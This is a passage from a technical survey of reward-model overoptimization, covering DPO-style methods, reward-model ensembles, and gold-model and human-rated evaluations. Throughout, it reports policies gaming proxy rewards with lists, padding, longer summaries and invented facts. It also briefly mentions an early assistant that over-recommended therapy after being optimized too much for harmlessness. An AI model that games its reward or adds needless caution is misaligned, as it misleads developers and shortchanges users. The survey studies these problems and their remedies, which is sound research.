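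*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) showed that this relation fails when β is very small. At the start of training, the slope of DPO's loss with respect to the log-probability gap is −β/2, so reducing β also weakens each update. With a 4-billion-parameter model and plain gradient descent, the KL divergence reached 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01, and at much smaller β the policy hardly moved. Optimizers that rescale their updates hide part of this effect. Measuring the KL divergence is therefore a more reliable way to tell how far a DPO policy has moved than inferring it from β.

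### The 2024 experiment

Direct methods train on a fixed set of preference pairs. The policy generates no new answers during training, and no model scores unfamiliar ones. The usual explanation of overoptimization, that the policy finds unfamiliar answers the reward model overrates, therefore doesn't apply.

Rafailov and colleagues used 92,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries from the 2020 summarization study. The policies were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which they had first fine-tuned on the same task. They trained each size separately with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, for a total of 63 runs of one epoch (one pass through the data) each.

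A win rate replaced the gold reward. GPT-4 compared the policy's summary with the one in the dataset for each of 256 held-out posts, with the two presented in random order. A win rate near 50% from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the overall shape of a curve is more reliable than the difference between two neighboring points.

With all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Many runs with a small β reached their highest win rate after about a quarter of the epoch, then declined while the KL divergence kept growing. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar curves for DPO and SLiC on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found the same rise and fall with their own method, which is related to SLiC, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 9-billion-parameter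 Gemma 2.

The timing of DPO's decline bears on a disagreement about its cause. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) treats DPO's problem as overfitting to the training pairs, which makes it different from exploiting a reward model. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that overoptimization is not ordinary overfitting, because the data omit most possible answers and so can't be used to tell what would happen if the policy gave them. A quarter of the way through its first pass, a model has seen about 23,000 pairs, each once. Memorization is unlikely to cause a decline that starts so early, which favors Huang and Zhan's view.

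IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO or SLiC, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no decline. The researchers who proposed IPO had argued that DPO's loss, which can always fall further, does not enforce the KL constraint. However, IPO's runs also stayed closer to the base policy at the same β, where the other methods had not yet declined much either, so some of its advantage may come from moving a shorter distance.

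The 1-billion-parameter model did worst. It drifted furthest at the same β, and its win rate started falling almost at once. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2022 result that a policy's size hardly affects where the gold reward peaks, because Gao and colleagues optimized both of their policies against the same proxy. In a direct method the policy supplies its own reward, so a smaller policy means a smaller reward model, and smaller reward models overoptimized sooner in 2022. The 2024 experiment changed both sizes together, so it can't separate their effects.

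### Length, accuracy and loss

Earlier work on DPO had shown that answers grow longer throughout training, while their quality stops improving after some point. Rafailov and colleagues tested a length correction on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction raised the length-adjusted win rate, but it did worse than standard DPO at small KL divergence, and the win rate still rose and then fell. They interpret this to mean that policies also exploit features other than length.

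They also measured how well the length of an answer alone predicted its implicit reward. Length was a much better predictor for the smallest model, and a better one for runs that stayed close to the base policy. They suggest that a model relies on simple features when it has little capacity or is kept close to the base policy. The measure is flawed because an answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens. That sum tends to grow with length whenever the average token contributes a positive amount, even if the model has learned nothing about length.

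The decline can't be reliably detected by checking how often the implicit reward ranks the chosen answer first. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models were better at both, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

The training loss did not track the win rate either, partly because DPO's loss depends on β and the log-probability gap only through their product. A gap of 10 nats at β = 0.1 and a gap of 100 nats at β = 0.01 both give a loss of 0.31. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold. Comparing losses across values of β would therefore hide any link between loss and quality. The finding about accuracy is harder to explain this way, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

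### Fitting the 2022 formula to win rates

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the 2022 reinforcement learning formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d), with the win rate as R. Its typical error was about half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. The quadratic is a weak baseline because KL divergence is d², so its only non-constant terms are d² and d⁴. It therefore starts out flat in d, whereas the reinforcement learning formula starts out steep.

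A quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n sampling, fit the 2024 data about as well as the 2022 logarithmic formula. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve in d, but they don't favor the logarithm over the parabola.

Another problem is that the formula gives zero at d = 0. This suited the 2022 data because Gao and colleagues had shifted the gold scores so that the base policy averaged zero. A base policy's win rate, however, is above zero, because a fine-tuned model already beats some of the summaries in the dataset. One could subtract that win rate before fitting or add a constant to the formula, but the text of the 2024 paper describes neither step.

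Without such an adjustment, the formula fails near the base policy. If the win rate peaks at 60% when d = 3, the formulas for the peak give β = 0.20 and α = 0.42. The curve then predicts a win rate of 28% at d = 0.5 and 9% at d = 0.1, but a policy that has barely moved should win about as often as the base policy. Beyond d = 8.2, the predicted win rate is negative.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported that the formula accurately described their win rates, with six settings for each model. They replaced d with the average margin between chosen and rejected answers, measured in log-probability per token, which avoids calculating a KL divergence. Unlike a distance, this margin can be nonzero for the starting model, and it can be negative, where log d is undefined. Their starting models already won 24% and 49% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model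 judges the answers.

### What the pairs leave open

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the preference pairs constrain the policy. The loss depends only on the probabilities the policy assigns to answers in the dataset, which contains a tiny fraction of all possible answers.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, y1, y2 and y3, and the data contain two comparisons of y1 with y2, in which one judge preferred y1 and the other preferred y2. The total loss is g(x) + g(−x), which for DPO and IPO is lowest at x = 0, when y1 and y2 keep the ratio they had under the base policy. The loss does not depend on the probability of y3.

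| Policy | y1 | y2 | y3 | Total DPO loss | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.39 | 0 |
| Mostly y3 | 5% | 5% | 90% | 1.39 | 1.15 |
| Hardly any y3 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 1.39 | 0.18 |

All three policies minimize the loss, including the second, which is useless if y3 is nonsense. SLiC constrains the policy even less, because every x between −1 and 1 gives the same total. An explicit KL penalty would favor the base policy here, but DPO's loss has none, and β only multiplies the log-probability gap.

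The example shows what the loss allows, which may differ from what training does. With only these two comparisons, training would never change the base policy, because the gradient of the loss is zero there. In a real model, the same parameters set the probabilities of all answers, so learning from other pairs can also change the probability of y3.

Rafailov and colleagues showed this in a small experiment in their 2024 paper. They used a recurrent neural network that made three choices in a row with three options each, giving 27 possible paths. They trained it on three example paths, then applied a direct method with a single preference between two of them. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, much of the probability moved to a few paths outside the preference data, while both paths in the pair could become much less likely. Repeated DPO runs gave noisy, differing results, as one would expect if many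 solutions fit equally well.

The probability of the chosen answers also falls when developers train full-sized language models with DPO. Since probabilities add up to one, answers outside the data must become more probable. Some of this shift seems to accompany improvement, because the win rate at first rose as the chosen summaries became less probable, and fell only later.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest a further mechanism but did not test it directly. One can read the policy's score for each token as including an estimate of the best possible continuation. That estimate is a soft maximum over all possible next tokens, most of which never appear in that position in the data. When β is small, the soft maximum is close to an ordinary maximum, so a single overrated token can dominate it. In effect, the policy then relies on a reward model's estimates for unfamiliar text, even though it generates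 no text during training.

### Remedies for direct methods

Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers reduces the problem, but Huang and colleagues note that this is often too costly. Most proposals therefore change the loss instead.

Wu and colleagues' method, RePO, keeps SLiC's hinge but divides each log-probability by the length of the answer and drops the extra term. It ignores any pair whose margin exceeds a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.4, it ignored 48% of pairs at step 200 and 58% at step 400. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 46.7% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, against 40.2% for DPO, and 73.6% with Gemma 2, against 70.4% for DPO. Performance rose and then fell as the cutoff increased, so developers must still find the right amount of optimization by tuning the cutoff.

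Huang and colleagues proposed chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) in 2024, after showing that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from relying on answers the data hardly cover. Their penalty adds the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average of π/π_base over the policy's own answers and so penalizes large increases in rare answers much more heavily than KL does. In the heavy-tailed example from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the policy's KL divergence approaches zero as the extreme answers it favors become rarer, but its chi-squared divergence grows. It is about 50 when the base policy gives such answers one time in a million and about 5,000 when it gives them one time in a trillion.

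χPO makes a small change to DPO. It replaces the implicit reward β log z with β(z + log z), where z is the ratio π/π_base, and also clips extreme differences. If the true rewards span a range R, the best policy under a KL penalty may make an answer up to about e^(R/β) times as probable as it was under π_base, while the limit under χPO is roughly 1 + R/β. When R/β is 10, those limits are about 22,000 and 11.

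Huang and colleagues proved that, with enough comparisons, χPO performs nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well. The number of comparisons it needs depends on how well the data cover that policy, while DPO can need far more because its number depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards are bounded and that the language model can represent the best penalized policy. The best value of β depends on quantities that developers don't know. Huang and colleagues also proved that a simpler fix, adding ordinary training on example answers to DPO, does not give the same guarantee for realistic models.

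*SquareχPO* (2025) adapts χPO to corrupted preference data and to differential privacy, which limits what a trained model can reveal about any one record. χPO assumes that the answers in the data came from the base policy, which often isn't true of public datasets. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They train several policies on separate parts of the data and combine them by a worst-case rule that favors answers on which the policies agree. Their guarantee, like that of χPO, depends on how well the data cover a single policy, but they proved it only for the tabular setting, where the policy has a separate entry for every prompt and answer.

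## Reward-model ensembles

Barla and colleagues adapted their worst-case rule from earlier work on reward-model ensembles, in which developers train several reward models and combine their scores into one proxy reward. A policy that optimizes a single reward model can get a high reward for any answer that the model overrates. If several models make different mistakes, the other models' scores can reveal the error.

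Two studies tested this idea in late 2023. Coste and colleagues wrote that cautious ways of combining scores "practically" eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce it but do not eliminate it. Later work has mostly supported the second conclusion, although the two studies' results conflict less than their wording suggests.

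### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose k reward models give an answer the scores r_1 to r_k. In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared three rules:

mean = (r_1 + … + r_k) / k

worst case = min(r_1, …, r_k)

uncertainty-weighted = mean − w × variance

The variance is the average squared difference between the scores and their mean, and w sets how heavily the rule penalizes disagreement.

An invented example shows how the rules differ. Someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and five reward models score two answers. One answer gives the time. The other discusses the popularity of eggs, and one of the models scores it far too high.

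| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the time | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Praises eggs | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.0, 6.0 | 1.32 | 0.00 | −1.42 |

Best-of-n sampling with the mean would choose the useless paragraph, because one very high score outweighs four low ones. The other two rules choose the useful answer, though in this example the uncertainty-weighted rule does so only if w is above about 0.06. With w = 0.5, it scores the paragraph lower than any of the five models did, because a wide spread lowers the score even when the outlier is high.

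The worst-case rule works only if the reward models share a zero point, which training on comparisons does not set. Adding a constant to one model's scores for a prompt does not change which answer has the highest mean score. But if one model scores every answer to a prompt five points lower than the others do, the lowest score always comes from that model, and the ensemble behaves like a single reward model. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the pair's average towards zero. Barla and colleagues solve the same problem for direct preference methods by centering each policy's implicit reward, using data that the policy was not trained on.

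*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats pessimism as the principle behind this use of ensembles and proposes replacing the single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards. One way to turn such a distribution into a single number is robust optimization, which assumes that the distribution Q may be wrong and looks for a worse distribution P, at a cost of τ for each nat of KL divergence between them. The lowest value of E_P[r] + τ × KL(P‖Q) is

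−τ log E_Q[e^(−r/τ)]

This follows from the inequality behind the square-root bound, with f = −r/τ. If Q gives equal weight to each of the five scores, the result approaches their mean as τ grows and the lowest score as τ shrinks. If Q is a normal distribution, the result equals the mean minus 1/(2τ) times the variance, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with w = 1/(2τ). The three rules can therefore be read as applying the same kind of pessimism to different degrees.

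### Five proxies that differ only in their random seed

In 2023, Coste and colleagues usually built an ensemble from five copies of one pretrained model, each trained with a different random seed. The seed set only the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. The main experiments used proxy reward models with 44 million parameters.

With noise-free labels, best-of-12,500 sampling with an ensemble gave a gold reward about 30% higher than the average from using each of the five proxies alone. The gain was about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples, but the mean rule overoptimized with the noisy labels.

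These percentages probably overstate what a developer would gain. They compare gold rewards at the largest n, where some of the single proxies were past their peaks, so a developer could have gotten part of the gain by choosing a smaller n. The percentages also depend on where zero falls on the gold scale, a problem that comparing answers directly avoids. With noisy labels, the ensembles' answers had a higher gold reward than a single proxy's about 58% of the time, whichever rule was used. With proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, the figure was 72% for the mean and 74% for the uncertainty-weighted rule.

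Increasing the ensemble from three to four members helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little. An ensemble also removes the need to pick a good seed, which is useful because held-out loss did not show which seeds were good.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five members' scores during PPO training. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized the mean, but only by about 20% when it optimized the uncertainty-weighted score. A policy that optimizes the mean can move towards answers that one or two members score too highly, and the variance penalty lowers the reward for those answers.

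### A smaller KL penalty

The cautious rules were less successful under PPO. Over 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced the fall in gold reward but did not prevent it. Adding a penalty with λ = 0.01 prevented the fall without noticeably reducing quality. A single proxy needed λ = 0.2 to prevent it, and its policy ended with a considerably lower gold reward.

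This is compatible with the 2022 finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping and doesn't improve the gold reward at a given KL distance, if the penalty determines how far the policy moves and the ensemble determines how good its answers are at that distance. A penalty of 0.2 probably stopped the single-proxy policy before its gold reward peaked, which would explain the lost quality. With an ensemble, the gold reward falls later and less steeply, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

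Coste and colleagues also extended PPO to 10,000 steps with the small penalty and noisy labels. They found that the gold reward stayed stable with the ensembles and concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. But a penalized policy can settle at some distance from the base policy however long training continues, so stability over more steps is weaker evidence than stability at a larger KL divergence.

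### Different pretraining runs

The five proxies in that experiment shared a pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that this made them too similar. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial parameters and the sample of text they were trained on. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. A fine-tuning ensemble combines five reward models from the same pretraining run, and a pretraining ensemble combines five from different runs.

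The experiments covered three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a dialogue helpfully, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with a news article. The reward models for the first two tasks were trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. Those for the third were trained on individual examples labeled for whether one text follows from another. Two models were used to evaluate the results. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data as the proxies. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data, which chose between the optimized policy's answer and the base policy's.

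The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but their scores differed on the answers that optimization selected. For Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter proxy scored its own best-of-64 choices an average of 2.21 points above the base policy's answers. This gain was 11% smaller when measured by proxies from the same pretraining run, and 24% smaller when measured by proxies from other runs. This suggests that a fine-tuning ensemble misses part of the error because its members share mistakes from pretraining.

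Pretraining ensembles did better than fine-tuning ensembles in best-of-n sampling. With 3-billion-parameter proxies and the larger T5 model as judge, best-of-64 summaries beat the base policy's 85.3% of the time with a single proxy, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with a pretraining ensemble. In best-of-32 sampling on the dialogue task, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. These ensembles used the mean of their members' rewards, which was usually the best rule or close to it. The more cautious rules were slightly better only with the smaller proxies on Reddit summaries.

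For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each strength of the KL penalty. A weaker penalty means heavier optimization. The table gives the T5 judge's average score for Reddit summaries when the ensembles averaged their members' rewards.

| Proxy parameters | Proxy reward | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | Single | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
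| 220 million | Fine-tuning ensemble | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| 220 million | Pretraining ensemble | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | Single | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million | Fine-tuning ensemble | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770 million | Pretraining ensemble | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | Single | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 3 billion | Fine-tuning ensemble | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| 3 billion | Pretraining ensemble | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

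With 770-million-parameter proxies, the score fell at the weakest penalty for a single proxy and for the fine-tuning ensemble, but kept rising for the pretraining ensemble. With the smallest proxies, even the pretraining ensemble overoptimized. With the largest proxies, the score did not fall in this range. On the factual summaries, both kinds of ensemble helped only a little.

### Errors that all members share

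Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for features that all the reward models overrated, using the 770-million-parameter proxies. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and people chose them no more often than they rejected them. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the post. The factual summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which makes factual errors easier to avoid.

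No rule for combining scores can correct such an error. Suppose the five models in the egg example score a bulleted list of egg facts at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2 and 1.8. The mean is 2.0, the worst case is 1.8 and the uncertainty-weighted score is 1.99, so all three rules rank the list above the useful answer. The variance is 0.02 for both answers, so it does not reveal the error.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, showed that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error that every member makes, so detecting one requires outside information about quality. If every member makes the same error h, the scores are the same as they would be if the answer were truly better by h and the members did not make that error.

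Partly shared errors also reduce the benefit of adding members. Let each of J members have an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors. The variance of the mean error is the sum of J variances σ² and J(J − 1) covariances ρσ², divided by J²:

Var = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

Averaging J reward models whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ gives the same variance as averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies that ρ is about 0.56. At that correlation, an ensemble of any size would be equivalent to at most 1.8 independent models. However, they measured the errors against another learned reward model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all members, so the true effective number may be somewhat higher.

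They also bounded how much best-of-n sampling can exploit these errors. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the ensemble mean overstates the quality of the selected answer by at most √(2 × Var × log n) on average, apart from a constant for each prompt. Four independent members would halve this bound, while four members equivalent to 1.5 independent ones would lower it by only 18%.

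In a test on grade-school math problems with up to 32 attempts each, an ensemble of five reward models clearly reduced the overstatement but raised the share of correct answers by only 2.8 percentage points over a single model (uncertainty range 0.3 to 5.8). No other rule for combining the scores, including the worst case and a penalty for uncertainty, was reliably better than the mean. The test covered one task and a small language model that solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so modest differences between the rules could have gone unnoticed.

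### Why the two conclusions differ

The amount of optimization explains part of the disagreement, but not for best-of-n sampling, where Coste and colleagues optimized further and still found no fall in gold reward with the cautious rules. They went to 8.4 nats, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at n = 64, or 3.2 nats. Eisenstein and colleagues' evidence of failure comes from reinforcement learning, which moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling did. Coste and colleagues also saw the gold reward fall under PPO until they added a KL penalty. The two studies therefore agree that, without the penalty, ensembles weaken overoptimization under reinforcement learning but do not always prevent it.

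The choice of judge matters more. In the 2023 experiment by Coste and colleagues, the gold reward model produced the labels, and the added noise was random. Random mistakes don't favor any particular kind of answer, and different seeds can fit them differently, so combining the scores helps. Human preferences can contain a slight, systematic bias toward long or heavily copied summaries, and every proxy learns it from the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues found less overoptimization with their T5 judge, which had also learned from that data, than with PaLM 2. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the win rate fell as KL divergence increased.

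The answers printed in the 2023 paper by Coste and colleagues contain flaws that a gold reward can miss. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained with the uncertainty-weighted rule named the right one but placed it about 70 miles east of the city, when it is less than 20 miles south of the center. When asked for an analogy for cloud computing, the same policy compared it to a library, then wrote several times that users can access their data "quickly and easily". Coste and colleagues considered these answers strong, and they were better than the endless repetition from a policy trained on a single proxy, but the ensemble had not removed the padding or the invented facts.

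Eisenstein and colleagues pointed out that disagreement between ensemble members often measures uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimates it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can push a policy into that region, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* likewise concluded in 2025 that ensembles cannot eliminate the problem without additional information about unfamiliar answers.

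### Cheaper ensembles and averaged weights

Five reward models need about five times the memory and computation of one, and a pretraining ensemble also needs several pretraining runs. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested a smaller design with one shared network and three separate scoring layers. They used the lowest of the three scores as the proxy reward. Under PPO, this design reached a gold reward similar to that of an ensemble of three complete models, and both overoptimized less than a single model. The reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold reward model was a 6.7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

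Separate scoring layers matched an ensemble whose members already shared a pretrained model. This comparison gives little evidence about how either design would perform against an ensemble of separately pretrained models, and a gold reward model from the same family may share some of the proxies' errors. Separate scoring layers may also provide less diversity than other designs that need little compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that added small trainable modules to a common network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of scoring layers.

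Ramé and colleagues introduced weight-averaged reward models (WARM) in 2024. They fine-tuned several reward models from the same starting model with different settings, then averaged their parameters to obtain one network. Scoring an answer therefore takes no more compute than with a single reward model. But the members must share a starting point, so the method is a form of fine-tuning ensemble. WARM has become a standard comparison for new methods. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), for example, used an average of six models as a baseline, alongside five-member ensembles with all three of the rules above.

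Averaging reward models cannot remove a bias they all share. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM and two other reward models designed to resist reward hacking in a setting where the reward models scored biased answers higher. Under PPO, the share of biased answers rose with all three, much faster with WARM than with the other two.

### Whether ensembles change alpha, beta or the peak

None of these studies fitted the 2022 formulas to ensembles. Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues, and Ahmed and colleagues plotted gold rewards against KL divergence but reported no values of α and β. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues mentioned ensembles as a remedy but fitted their law only to single proxies.

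Theory suggests that ensembles should change both coefficients. In the earlier model, where the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise of equal variance, best-of-1,000 sampling gains 2.29 in gold reward. Averaging five proxies with independent noise raises this to 2.96, while an average worth 1.5 independent proxies raises it to 2.51. Gao and colleagues interpreted α as capturing the early shortfall from noise, which would mean that reducing noise raises α. Removing exploits that only some members overrate should mainly lower β, but errors that all members share would keep it above zero.

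Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). Coste and colleagues saw no peak before d = 2.9 with the cautious rules, which implies that β was at most about 17% of α. This bound doesn't determine either coefficient, because a higher α and a lower β both move the peak outward. If a peak is visible, its height H and distance D give both coefficients, α = 2H/D and β = H/D².

The reinforcement learning results of Eisenstein and colleagues point more towards an effect on β. On Reddit summaries with a strong penalty of λ = 0.3, single proxies and ensembles of the same size differed by at most 0.09 in the T5 judge's score. The gap widened as the penalty weakened, and at λ = 0.01 the pretraining ensembles scored 0.6 to 1.0 higher. One would expect this pattern if an ensemble mainly reduced the later loss. But the same λ can lead to different KL divergences with different proxies,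 so a proper test would fit both coefficients to the gold reward at measured distances.

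## Human judges, hand-written rewards and recent models

In nearly all the experiments so far, a model judged the answers, usually a large reward model and sometimes a language model such as GPT-4. In a few studies, people rated the optimized answers, and one of these studies found a clear rise and fall in the ratings. Results vary more when the proxy is a hand-written formula. The gold reward has sometimes dropped abruptly, and in one case it never rose.

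### Summaries that people rated

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train several policies against the same 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. They varied the strength of the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the base policy than others, then asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. The study used human judgments rather than a gold reward model, so this rise and fall in quality can't be an artifact of one. Experiments with gold reward models were still finding the same pattern in 2026.

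Halving the KL penalty multiplied the policy's KL divergence from the base policy by five. Three of the policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained against this reward model had penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and their KL divergences were 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats.

The paper also prints summaries from a policy about 250 nats away. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended by begging for help. The summary of a post about a work computer used the same misspelled verb and a similar ending. Both summaries conveyed roughly what the posts were about, but no labeler would have considered them well written.

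Stiennon and colleagues also had people judge best-of-n summaries for n up to 2,048, which is 6.6 nats. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, an older metric not trained on preferences. With ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level, then fell faster. So by 2020 people had already seen overoptimization against both a formula and a learned reward model.

### Partial evidence from 2021 and 2022

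In 2021, Nakano and colleagues also used human judges, who preferred best-of-64 answers to those of the reinforcement learning policy, which had moved much further from the base policy. This would happen if human preference rose and then fell with distance from the base policy, but the two results came from different methods, so they aren't points on a single curve.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, found that reward grew roughly linearly with d, the square root of the KL divergence. The reward in question was the score of a reward model, not a human rating. A short argument explains the straight line. Let ε be the size of a small change to the policy. The reward changes by about aε, for some constant a, because nobody has yet optimized the base policy for reward and so small changes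 can still improve it. The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero at the base policy, so it has no term in ε and grows like bε². Replacing ε with √(KL/b) gives

gain ≈ (a/√b) × √KL

The Anthropic researchers guessed that the line might also be an upper limit on reward. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues proved a limit of this form for normally distributed rewards.

The Anthropic researchers looked for overoptimization by splitting their comparisons into two halves and training separate reward models on each, at seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They optimized policies against models from the first half and scored them with models from the second. The two sets of models gave similar scores early in training, but later the second set gave lower ones. Larger reward models were more robust. The researchers called these results inconclusive because models trained on the two halves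 might fail in the same ways. They considered it more rigorous to have people compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training, but this is slow and expensive.

Many of their early policies also recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimized these policies too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A later policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within that range. A policy at a given KL divergence can therefore be past the peak for one quality and short of it for another, which a curve of average reward would hide.

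### Curves from human ratings in 2026

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, drew their curves directly from human ratings, using existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. In most tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy reward and the average of the others' ratings as the gold reward. They then tilted the collection towards items with a high proxy reward and tracked the average gold reward.

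For small amounts of optimization, they showed that the gain in gold reward is approximately

gain = A·d + B·d²

This has the same form as the 2022 best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. Here, however, the coefficients follow from a calculation. Let Z be the proxy reward in standard deviations from its mean, J the gold reward minus its mean, and s the strength of the tilt. If the proxy's distribution is symmetric, then for small s

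gain ≈ E[JZ]·s + ½E[JZ²]·s² and KL ≈ ½s²

The second expression gives s = √2·d. Substituting this into the first gives A = √2·E[JZ] and B = E[JZ²]. A skewed proxy adds a correction to B.

A is therefore 1.41 times the gold reward's standard deviation, multiplied by the correlation between proxy and gold. It equals the slope of the square-root bound when the proxy is perfect, and half that slope when the correlation is 0.5. B is negative when items with extreme proxy scores, high or low, tend to be worse than average. If proxy and gold are jointly normal, B is zero and the line stays straight, which agrees with the earlier result that ordinary noise never produces a fall in gold reward.

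Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in each collection and predicted the curve for the other 70%. Using both coefficients gave smaller errors than using A alone, so correlation was not enough to predict the gain.

These curves can't show a peak because they stop at a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, below the 0.19 that best-of-2 sampling reaches. Choi and colleagues warn that a negative B indicates early flattening, not a later fall. They also trained a language model with DPO, and a reward model scored its gain at about half that of the idealized tilt at the same KL divergence.

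Other recent experiments still rely on gold reward models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used the same 7-billion-parameter gold model that Coste and colleagues used in 2023. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports how often a policy's answers beat reference answers according to a gold reward model.

### What a gold reward model leaves out

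Researchers usually choose a gold reward model much larger than the proxy. Coste and colleagues explained in 2023 that this imitates reality, where human preferences are too complex for a limited network to capture. The 2025 study of iterated training also justifies its choice of gold model by the difference in size. But a larger model trained on the same kind of data may share the smaller one's mistakes.

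In the 2020 summarization study, Stiennon and colleagues measured how often their two reward models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with each other and with a human labeler about which of two summaries was better.

| Who is compared | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| The two reward models | 71.4% | 76.6% |
| Smaller model and one labeler | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| Larger model and one labeler | 62.3% | 66.5% |

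The reward models agreed with each other more often than either agreed with a person. Noise in individual labels explains part of the difference. When Stiennon and colleagues combined the votes of at least three labelers on the news summaries, the smaller model agreed with the combined vote 82.5% of the time and the larger one 80.0%, though with standard errors of about six points. The reward models may therefore share mistakes, but the table doesn't prove that they do.

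Their tests on edited summaries give stronger evidence. Labelers improved some summaries by shortening them, and other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time. Both reward models scored it higher only about two-thirds of the time. If the smaller model had been the proxy and the larger one the gold reward model, both would have undervalued brevity, and the gold curve would have understated the harm from padding.

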